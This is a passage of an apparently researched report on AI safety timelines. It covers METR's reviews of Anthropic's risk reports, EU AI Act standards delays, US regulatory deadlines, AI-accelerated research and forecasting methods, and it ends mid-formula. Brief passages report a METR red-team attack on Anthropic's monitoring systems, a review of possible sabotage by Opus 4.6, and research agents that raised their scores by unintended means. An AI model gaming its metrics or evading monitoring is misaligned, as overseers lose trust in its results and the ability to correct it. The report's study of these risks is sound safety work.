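Companies have let outsiders test their models for years. OpenAI, for example, has supported independent tests of early versions since GPT-4. Some evaluators have recently gained much deeper access. METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

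The best evidence on timing comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information. In those cases, Anthropic asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report. Anthropic sought reviews of earlier reports voluntarily, so 30 days is a useful benchmark for METR's reviews but was not a deadline for them.

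METR published its review of a report on possible sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 12 March 2026, 30 days after Anthropic released the report. METR's review of part of the first Risk Report appeared on 8 May, 73 days after Anthropic published that report on 24 February. If METR received the Risk Report on the day of publication, its review took 2.4 times as long as the 30-day target.

The later review also shows why a company shouldn't check its own tests. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The company had relied partly on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported Opus 4.6 automating research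 in any key field. The lack of public reports was evidence only because the model had already been in use for about three months, so it could not have informed the decision to release it.

Evaluators who work inside a company could see problems earlier. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

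Both announcements described arrangements the companies had already made, so they are weak evidence of whether companies keep to their dates. Anthropic's evaluators already had access when the company made its announcement, and OpenAI had reached agreements for a first phase of work. Both arrangements give outsiders access and a right to publish, but the company still decides whether to delay a release if an evaluator needs another month to finish a test.

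## Have AI laws and technical standards arrived on schedule?

AI rules that needed only a start date have mostly begun on time, but those that required technical standards to be written first have not. In July 2026, the European Union postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI systems by 12 to 16 months. Similar delays are common in other fields of regulation.

### How often agencies meet deadlines set by law

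In the United States, Congress often passes a law in outline and sets a deadline for a federal agency to write the detailed rules. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, analysed 2,684 such deadlines from 1995 to 2014 and found that agencies met 47.4% of them. Atherley resolved doubtful cases in the agencies' favour, counting interim rules as finished and reading vague dates leniently. But the analysis left out more than 1,600 other deadlines, mostly because the records were incomplete, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

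*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that agencies finished rules an average of 386 days after the deadline, or 508 days for the more significant rules, as Wu (2025) reports in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*. A delay of 386 days gives a schedule ratio of about 2.1 on a one-year deadline and 1.5 on a two-year one. The averages cover only finished rules, and *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, a study of rules with deadlines between 1995 and 2012, notes that agencies never issue some of the rules Congress requires.

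Many of the deadlines were unrealistic from the start. Atherley says that an agency needs 500 to 600 days on average to turn a proposed rule into a final one, yet Congress often demands action within two years. At 550 days, a two-year deadline leaves about six months to draft the proposal, and the average agency would miss a one-year deadline even if it had a proposal ready on the first day. Legislators could have learned this from the record, but they don't have to do the work, and a short deadline lets them look decisive.

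Congress set many such deadlines at once in the Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled financial regulation in July 2010. The act required about 400 rules, many of them within a year. The law firm Davis Polk tracked the agencies' progress in its *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013), *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) and *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2015).

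| Date | Months since the law passed | Deadlines passed | Of these, rules now final | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | 36 | 279 | 107 | 38% |
| July 2014 | 48 | 280 | 153 | 55% |
| September 2015 | 62 | 271 | 193 | 71% |

Davis Polk counted a deadline as missed only if the rule was still unfinished on the day of the report, as InvestmentNews explained in *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary* (2011). A rule that arrived two years late therefore moved from "missed" to "met", so the falling share of missed deadlines doesn't mean that agencies became more punctual. The figures do show how long the work took. If progress was steady between the first two reports, half the rules were final about 45 months after the law passed, which would be 3.7 times the planned duration for a rule due after one year and 1.9 times for one due after two. After 62 months, agencies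 had still finished fewer than 80% of the rules.

Counts of the rules also differ. A congressional tracker cited by Wu listed only 224 rules as written by May 2023, but Davis Polk had already counted 249 final rules in 2015, so the two must define a rule differently.

The number of deadlines alone doesn't explain the poor record. Atherley found that agencies met more than 70% of 188 deadlines in 2000 but under 35% of 180 in 2011, when many of the Dodd-Frank rules were due. The later rules were probably harder or had less time allowed. An agency's record can also look better or worse depending on which law one examines. The Environmental Protection Agency met 64.5% of its deadlines in Atherley's data, the best rate among the ten agencies with the most deadlines. But government auditors cited by Wu found that it had missed 256 of 338 deadlines under the Clean Air Act.

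Agencies meet deadlines much more often when a court sets them. In Atherley's data, they met nearly 80% of just under 600 court deadlines. In one case, campaigners and a trade union asked the workplace safety agency in 1993 to limit exposure to hexavalent chromium, a toxic industrial compound. Little happened for almost a decade. After a court ruled against the agency in 2002, the two sides agreed dates for a proposed rule in October 2004 and a final rule in February 2006, and the agency met both.

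Fear of the court is one explanation. Another is that the agency had agreed to those dates and knew more about the work than Congress does when it passes a law. Court deadlines also fall mostly on two agencies, which may have learned to handle them. The overall rate is close to that of the thesis students with an outside deadline. A deadline in a law deserves that much trust only if someone can enforce it.

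Atherley reviews studies that link deadlines to somewhat faster rulemaking, but also to weaker analysis and a higher risk of mistakes. Wu proposes lighter court review as a reward for agencies that meet their deadlines, but concedes that less review could lead to worse rules.

### A European precedent

The EU's rules on medical devices fell behind schedule before its rules on AI did. The Medical Devices Regulation came into force in May 2017 and was due to apply three years later. In April 2020, legislators postponed that date by a year because of the pandemic, through Regulation (EU) 2020/561.

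That delay had little to do with planning, but the next one did. Devices certified under the old rules had until May 2024 to get new certificates, but the notified bodies that assess devices lacked the capacity to check them all in time. In March 2023, Regulation (EU) 2023/607 extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for riskier devices and the end of 2028 for the rest. Measured from May 2017, the transition would take 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as planned. Even a manufacturer that did everything right could have missed the original deadline while waiting for an assessor.

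### The missing standards for the EU AI Act

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law's most detailed duties concern high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The law addresses problems such as bias, unreliable behaviour and vulnerability to attack only in broad terms. It requires these systems to be accurate and secure but doesn't specify which tests would prove that.

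Harmonised standards fill this gap. The Commission asks Europe's two main standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn a legal requirement into technical instructions. Once the Commission lists the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law. Companies may devise their own method instead, but then they have to convince a regulator that it is good enough. Makers of some products can also use harmonised standards instead of paying an outside assessor.

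Companies therefore needed the standards early enough to redesign, test and document their systems before the rules applied. The dates below come mainly from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Commission requests standards, due in April 2025 |
| April 2025 | Standards bodies miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | Commission extends the deadline to August 2025 |
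| August 2025 | Standards bodies miss the new deadline |
| July 2026 | Standards bodies publish the first standard, EN 18286 |
| October 2026 | EN 18286 takes legal effect, with the rest still unfinished |

The plan allowed 23 months. The first standard took 41 months to acquire legal effect, a schedule ratio of 1.8, and the ratio for the full set will be higher. This delay of about 80% already exceeds the 20% to 50% typical of infrastructure projects. The Commission accounts for about three of the 41 months. The standards bodies adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's listing took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Counting only to July gives 38 months and a ratio of about 1.7.

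The ratio is only 1.5 against the extended deadline. But the Commission set that deadline after the first had passed and allowed only about two more months, so it is little evidence of how long anyone originally expected the work to take.

EN 18286 covers how a company that supplies AI systems should organise its quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) notes that it is one part of a broader suite, so a company can't use it alone to show that its system meets all the requirements.

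One likely cause of the delay is that the Commission requested the standards 13 months before the AI Act was signed, so the committees had to start work while legislators were still changing the law. Starting early made sense given the deadline, but it meant that some work might need redoing.

Outsiders may find it hard to judge how much work on the standards remains. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the standards' development more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). By October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, so there is no schedule for them.

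### How the EU moved its dates

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would postpone the high-risk rules. The rules would start a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Legislators preferred certainty, so they made those dates the fixed start dates.

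The result was the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The official text records Parliament's position on 16 June 2026, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signature on 8 July, so the adoption date of 29 May given by European Parliament Research is wrong. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to apply.

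The postponement moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Measured from August 2024, when the AI Act came into force, the first wait grew from 24 to 40 months, a ratio of 1.7, and the second from 36 to 48 months, a ratio of 1.3.

Most other parts took effect on schedule. Eight banned practices, including social scoring, have been illegal since February 2025, and duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot since August 2026. One transparency duty, the marking of AI-generated content, was delayed by four months, but only for systems already on the market, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.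 That delay ended on 2 December 2026, the same day a ninth ban took effect, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators had added the ban through the same regulation that postponed the high-risk rules.

Because the standards are also late, the extra time helps companies less than it seems to. If the standards had arrived at the end of April 2025, makers of stand-alone systems would have had about 15 months to prepare. To give them the same 15 months before the new deadline of December 2027, the standards bodies would have had to finish the full set by early September 2026, but they had finished only one. If the rest take until mid-2027, companies will have about five months.

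Postponement also exempts more systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start needs to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament and Council confirmed that a company that sells one unit of a model before the start date can keep selling identical units under the exemption. A recruitment system launched in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old timetable, but may now be exempt unless its design changes significantly.

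The regulation also reduced some of the duties. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to use it, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. Legislators also took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime, though the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery, to apply by August 2028. If those requirements are weaker, part of the original law will have been cut back as well as delayed.

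### Late work and moved dates

A law can start late because the necessary work is unfinished or because legislators have changed their minds. These causes need separate forecasts, because the record of past standards can help estimate when a committee will finish, but not whether legislators will still want the law to start then.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which describes how developers can meet their duties on transparency, copyright and safety, was late. The AI Act required it by 2 May 2025, nine months after the law came into force, but the Commission published it on 10 July, a schedule ratio of 1.25. The duties still began on 2 August as planned, so developers had 23 days with the final text. A code is easier to produce than a harmonised standard because it carries less legal weight. A company that follows it is not presumed to have complied with the Act.

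Colorado's legislature delayed its AI law because lawmakers could not agree on amendments, not because a technical standard was unfinished. The 2024 act, which aims to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. In August 2025, lawmakers passed Senate Bill 25B-004, which moved the date to 30 June 2026. A forecaster who had studied only the speed of standards committees would have missed this risk.

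| Rule or document | Original date | What happened | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: eight banned practices | 2 Feb 2025 | Applied on time | none |
| EU: standards for high-risk systems | April 2025 | First took effect in October 2026 | late work |
| EU: code for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 | late work |
| EU: duties on general-purpose models | 2 Aug 2025 | Applied on time | none |
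| EU: telling people they face a chatbot | 2 Aug 2026 | Applied on time | none |
| EU: marking content from existing systems | 2 Aug 2026 | Moved to 2 Dec 2026 | political choice, to give companies time |
| EU: stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 Aug 2026 | Moved to 2 Dec 2027 | political choice, after late work |
| EU: high-risk systems in products | 2 Aug 2027 | Moved to 2 Aug 2028 | political choice, after late work |
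| Colorado: AI act | 1 Feb 2026 | Moved to 30 June 2026 | political choice |

"Applied on time" is a low bar, because a rule already in law takes effect on its date unless legislators intervene, even if no one is ready to enforce it. Some national governments were late in setting up the authorities meant to enforce the AI Act, and the European Parliament and Council gave this as a second reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

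### Was the EU right to postpone?

Negotiators said they wanted the delay to prevent legal uncertainty while standards were missing, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. A company that had to comply in August 2026 would have relied on its own interpretation of the law and might have had to redo its work when the standards appeared. Regulators in different countries could also have reached different conclusions about the same system. Banks welcomed the delay, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

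However, the postponement rewarded those who were late. The standards bodies missed two deadlines, and legislators responded by postponing the law. As a fallback, the Commission could issue guidance or write its own technical rules, known as common specifications, but the European Parliament and Council listed both among the things that had arrived late. National governments, some of which had been slow to set up their authorities, then approved the postponement through the Council. Companies that had spent money to be ready on time lost much of their advantage over those that had waited, and may be less likely to prepare early next time. People whose job or loan applications go through high-risk systems will also wait 16 months longer for the law's protection.

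Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the postponement for a different reason. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" by leaving those demands in place. If she is right, more time may not be enough, because requirements that companies find hard to meet may also be hard to turn into standards.

By the summer of 2026, postponing the stand-alone rules was probably the better choice, because keeping the date would not have produced the standards any sooner. The planning in 2025 is easier to criticise. When the first deadline passed, the Commission set a new one about two months away, which the standards bodies missed by at least a year. A realistic date would have let companies and legislators plan around the delay more than a year before the rules were due. ITER's managers also kept a date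 they could no longer meet.

The new timetable gives the standards bodies little extra reason to hurry. Legislators asked the Commission to have support ready "in due time" but set no date for the remaining standards. They did set a few dates for guidance, including 2 September 2027 for a document on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after selling them. That is only three months before the stand-alone rules begin. If the document were delayed as long as the code of practice was, companies would have about three weeks to use it before then.

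### The next deadlines in the United States

The American government has moved faster, but with less binding measures. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

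These dates are 28 and 59 days after the announcement. The first should be fairly easy to meet, since a company can hire an auditor by signing a contract, and much of the preparation may have happened since September. The January date is harder to judge because it depends on how detailed the standards have to be. If the auditors are supposed to use the standards, the companies will have hired their auditors a month before anyone knows exactly what to check. A short list of principles could be ready by then, but auditors would have to decide for themselves what counts as good enough, as European companies have had to do under the AI Act.

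## Which past projects are a fair comparison for AI safety work?

Different parts of AI safety work need different comparisons. Software projects are a reasonable guide to how long it takes to build a test, and earlier regulations to how long it takes to set standards. But no set of finished projects closely matches the search for a new safety method. Progress in AI also weakens all these comparisons, because some research that used to take years now takes days.

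Choosing a fair comparison is difficult because every programme belongs to many reference classes. Suppose a company gives a team 12 months to build a test of whether an AI model is hiding its abilities. The team is writing software, doing research and working towards a company goal, and its test may end up in a technical standard. The table shows how long the work would take if it ran as late as various projects described earlier.

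| Comparison | Schedule ratio | Forecast for a 12-month plan |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's finished safety goals (median) | just under 1.0 | about 12 months |
| Public-sector IT projects (typical) | 1.24 | 15 months |
| Nuclear plants and waste stores (median) | 1.4 | 17 months |
| Students' theses (average) | 1.6 | 20 months |
| First European standard for the AI Act | 1.8 | 21 months |
| Curriculum teams that finished | 3.5 to 5 | 42 to 60 months |

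The last row compares the seven to ten years that Seymour Fox recalled with the two years that Kahneman's team expected, because nobody recorded what the other teams had planned. The row also leaves out the 40% of teams that never finished. Each row is a legitimate outside view, but the forecasts range from one year to five. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Even closely related classes of project can have very different cost overruns. According to *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024), the average cost overrun is 120% for nuclear power plants and 238% for nuclear waste projects. A planner who used power plants to budget for a waste store would therefore allow for only about half the likely overrun.

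A narrow class of similar projects usually has only a few members, and broadening it adds projects that are less alike. Suppose schedule ratios within each class have a standard deviation of 0.6. The average of five close matches then has a standard error of 0.6/√5, or about 0.27, while the average of 100 looser matches has a standard error of 0.06. But if the true average for the looser matches is 0.2 too high for the team's kind of work, their typical error is √(0.06² + 0.2²), or about 0.21. The broad class is still slightly better, and the narrow one would need at least nine projects to beat it. Anthropic has only six finished goals with a schedule ratio, so even a team there should also look at other organisations' projects.

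### Looking for the same causes of delay

One way to narrow the choice is to look for past projects that share AI safety work's main risks of delay. A one-off design is risky because nobody has practised the work, as ITER's builders found with parts that no one had made before. When parts depend on each other, one fault can delay many tasks. Long projects give sponsors more time to lose interest or change the plan. If the goal is vague, people can disagree about whether the work is finished. If many parties have to agree, any of them can delay the project.

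Nobody has measured these features across AI safety programmes, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

| Feature | Research agenda | Testing regime | Standards programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off design | High: nobody knows which method will work | Medium: the software is ordinary, but what it measures is often new | Medium: committees know how to write standards, but not for AI |
| Interdependent parts | Low: one experiment can fail without stopping the others | High: a test is little use without a threshold and safeguards | High: companies need the whole set of standards |
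| Long duration | High: often several years | Low for one test, but new models need new tests | High: more than three years so far in Europe |
| Vague goals | High: "solve" and "most problems" are hard to define | High: people disagree about what counts as dangerous | Medium: the law is vague, but a published standard is easy to recognise |
| Many parties | Low: usually one company or institute | Medium: the developer and outside evaluators | High: committees, governments and companies |

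A research agenda therefore most resembles attempts to get energy from fusion or to simulate a human brain. A standards programme is closer to Europe's medical device rules and to American rulemaking. In a testing regime, building the software resembles other IT projects, while agreeing on a threshold is more like negotiating a regulation. A planner can forecast each part from its own class of past projects, but the regime is ready only when its slowest part is.

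Flyvbjerg's group found similar tails in the costs of small, medium and large IT projects, so the small size of most safety programmes is not a good reason to dismiss the record of large projects. A more serious objection is that safety research is too new to compare with anything.

### Are unusual projects really unusual?

Planners in many fields object that their project is too unusual to compare with others. Flyvbjerg's *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) calls this "uniqueness bias", the tendency of planners and managers to see their projects as singular. He thinks new technology encourages the bias by making a project look more different from others than it is. If he is right, people who work on AI safety are especially prone to it.

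Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, tested whether projects tend to have worse results when their leaders see them as unique. They contacted 365 organisations, of which 34 had suitable records and agreed to share them. They interviewed the leaders of 219 finished IT projects, nearly all in the private sector. Each leader rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

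Projects with higher ratings went further over budget, by about five percentage points for each point on the scale. The risk of an extreme cost overrun, which the team defined as 76% or more, rose from 1% at the bottom of the scale to 37% at the top. (The coefficients they print imply about 30% at the top.)

But the study found no link between uniqueness ratings and delay. Among the 108 projects with schedule data, the correlation was 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A sample of that size could miss a weak link but probably not a strong one. The study is therefore evidence that managers who think their projects are unique tend to overspend, not that they finish later.

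It is also uncertain whether believing a project is unique leads to overruns or overruns lead to the belief. The interviews took place after the projects had ended, so a leader whose budget had doubled may have decided only then that the project was exceptional. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out statistically. They think the belief probably came first, because leaders gave higher uniqueness ratings to projects with complex processing, unknowns in the design or shifting requirements. Those features could cause overruns directly, but none helped to predict extreme overruns once the team allowed for the uniqueness rating.

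The best evidence that managers exaggerate is that the team found an earlier or simultaneous project of a similar kind for every one of the 59 projects rated seven or higher. One manager in the Czech Republic had called a project absolutely unique when it was the installation of a standard warehouse package that the company already ran at nearly 1,000 other sites.

A precedent is much easier to find for warehouse software than for a method of detecting deception in AI. All 59 projects had precedents, so we can't learn from the study how projects without one turn out. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that such projects hardly exist. They point out that even the leaders of the Apollo programme objected when people treated the Moon landings as exceptional, because hundreds of earlier spaceflights had supplied much of the necessary knowledge.

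They also describe how a Swedish official used overruns on past projects to estimate the cost of work that had no close precedent. Sweden had to estimate the cost of dismantling its nuclear power plants, which almost no country had done. Consultants had put the risk of a cost overrun below that of ordinary roads and railways. The official thought this made no sense, since the nuclear work would take far longer and nobody had much experience of it. Sweden therefore used the overruns on transport projects as a minimum, which it could revise as it learned more.

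If ordinary public-sector IT projects typically take 24% longer than planned, a safety team building a new kind of test should allow for an overrun of at least 24%. This reasoning holds only if the test is at least as hard to schedule as those projects, which might not be true if AI agents do much of the work far faster than people do.

### Research that AI has made much faster

Mathematics provides one example. Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. He had a five-year grant, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

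Dozens of Claude agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, less than 1% of the length of the grant. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that they worked from 7 to 17 August 2026, largely on their own with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, and wrote 13 million lines of Lean.

The 11 days cover only the successful run. In earlier attempts, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after researchers gave them Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others. The agents also had a published proof to follow and a large library of existing Lean code. But even if the failed attempts took several months, the work went far faster than the human-led project had planned.

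The Fermat agents were translating an argument that people had already found, but AI has also helped to answer an open question. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude in November 2026. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. A forecaster who judged the problem's difficulty by that long wait would have expected it to stay open for many more years.

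The closest example from safety research concerns the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team studied in 2023: how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave it to nine Claude agents. (Jan Leike, who had co-led the OpenAI team, is one of the co-authors.) They trained a strong "student" model using only the judgements of a weak "teacher", and measured the share of the gap between the two that they closed:

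share of gap closed = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

The "score with correct answers" is the student's score when researchers train it on the right answers instead of the teacher's. A result of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the student's score.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total, probably far more than the two people did, but a planner who cares about the finish date can ignore that difference as long as computing power is available.

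The result was less impressive outside the original experiment. One of the agents' best ideas also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one idea in the system Anthropic uses to train its own models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents had also found ways to raise their scores that the researchers had neither intended nor predicted. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing good measures of success is replacing having and testing ideas as the main difficulty in alignment research.

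In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner later applied the approach to a wider range of safety problems. They asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks can measure, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods significantly reduced the behaviour they targeted. Anthropic cautions that such benchmarks are only proxies for how models misbehave in real use, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training.

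### Evidence of a smaller speed-up

People can overestimate how much AI helps them. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. They chose 246 of their own tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. The developers expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about 20% of their time, but their tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%.

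A developer who had planned on that saving would have allowed 8 days with AI for a task that normally takes 10, but would have needed almost 12, a schedule ratio of 1.5. Overestimating how much time AI saves can therefore be a new reason for schedules to be too optimistic.

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both results are compatible with no effect. METR (2026) thinks the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the size of the gain.

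Both trials used tools from 2025, so they don't show how much AI helps now. The first is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates. In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

A large gain in one activity can also become a much smaller gain overall. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what this meant for research. In his simplest model, if code output rises by a factor M and coding used to take up a share β of researchers' time, their total output rises by a factor

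U = M^β

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, U is √8, or about 2.8. Kwa settles on about 2.5 because some of the extra code is probably wordy or barely useful. Progress in AI also depends on computing power, which AI agents don't directly increase, so he uses a rough formula in which overall progress is multiplied by U^0.55. Under this formula, with U at 2.8, eight times as much code means about 1.8 times as much progress.

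METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a similar figure by a different method. METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives more detail. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On the benchmark index behind the estimate, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

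Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's access and its freedom to disclose the redactions still make the assessment more credible than a company's own announcement.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But the following month the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The situation may have changed within weeks, but the October statement deserves more weight because it was based on measurements.

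AI therefore seems to have roughly doubled the pace at one leading company, with a smaller or unmeasured effect at another. Even a doubling is far less than the gain in formal mathematics, so a safety team shouldn't divide its whole schedule by the speed-up that agents achieved on Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Which safety tasks can speed up?

Agents make the fastest progress when their work can be checked quickly and automatically. Lean accepts or rejects a proof without human review, and the agents in the weak-to-strong experiment could submit an answer for scoring at any time. Safety tasks vary widely in how well they allow this kind of checking.

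| Safety task | How to check the result | Likely gain from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding ways round safeguards | Try them on the safeguards | Large: Anthropic reached its goal 87 days early |
| Reducing bad behaviour that a benchmark measures | Run the benchmark again | Large on the benchmark, uncertain in real use |
| Writing software to run tests | Run it and review the code | Moderate to large |
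| Measuring how much AI helps novices in a laboratory | Wait for people to do the experiments | Small |
| Showing that a model has no hidden goals | Nobody has an agreed method | Unclear |
| Agreeing on a threshold or standard | Ask the parties whether they accept it | Small |

The slow parts of a programme limit how much it can gain overall. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor k, the whole job takes

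(1 − s) + s/k

of its original time. Suppose a team expects to spend 12 months building a test, and 70% of the work is coding and experiments that AI could do ten times as fast. The job would then take 12 × (0.3 + 0.07), or about 4.4 months. A standards committee that expects to take 24 months, but spends only 20% of that time drafting, would still need almost 20 months with the same tools. Its members would spend nearly all of that time on consultation, negotiation and votes.

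AI may change which past projects are relevant. For work that agents can do and check, recent AI-run projects are a better comparison than railways or older software projects, although companies are more likely to announce their successes than their failures. Older projects are still a fair comparison for laboratory trials and negotiations. Either comparison could fit a search for a new safety method, depending on whether researchers can find a measure of success that agents can't cheat.

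### When the target also moves

Faster AI research also means that the models safety work has to be ready for will arrive sooner. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took almost eight months to produce results. If capabilities now improve twice as fast, a study of the same length would fall behind by about 16 months of progress at the old rate.

Better models can also make testing harder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research were also getting harder to measure. A team that finishes building a test on time may find it too easy to measure what the newest models can do.

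Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is met when AI doubles the pace of progress, shows how hard it is to keep up. In early November 2026, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interpreted METR's evidence as showing that the company had already crossed it.

METR was more cautious. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. METR published that judgement on 5 November, nearly four months later.

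The team described earlier needs 15 months without help from AI to build a test for a model due in 18. If AI doubles the pace of capability research, the model arrives in month 9, and the team must work at least 15/9, or about 1.7, times as fast to finish in time. If AI can do a share s of the team's work, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − s), even if AI does that share instantly. The test will therefore be late unless AI can take over at least 40% of the work.

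## Which forecasting methods have made project dates more accurate?

Reference class forecasting has the strongest evidence of any method for setting realistic dates, although most tests of it have measured costs. Prediction markets have done well at a handful of companies. Less evidence supports simulating a schedule, breaking a task into parts or imagining failure in advance. All five methods change only the forecast, so none of them makes a project finish sooner.

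If a team moves its date from month 12 to month 18, it is more likely to meet it, whatever the work involves, but the new date is more accurate only if the team finishes closer to month 18 than to month 12. Some forecasting methods make a date neither more accurate nor easier to meet, and only make people less sure of it.

### Reference class forecasting

Flyvbjerg's 2006 procedure places a new project in the distribution of overruns from similar finished projects. In practice, planners usually choose an acceptable risk of missing the plan and read off the uplift, the percentage they must add to the plan to keep the risk at that level. If eight out of ten past projects overran by 60% or less, the uplift for an 80% chance of finishing on time (P80) is 60%, and a 12-month plan becomes about 19 months.

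A longer version, described by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, also uses what the planner knows about the project. The planner guesses where the project will fall in the distribution, then moves that guess towards the average of the class:

corrected ratio = m + r × (g − m)

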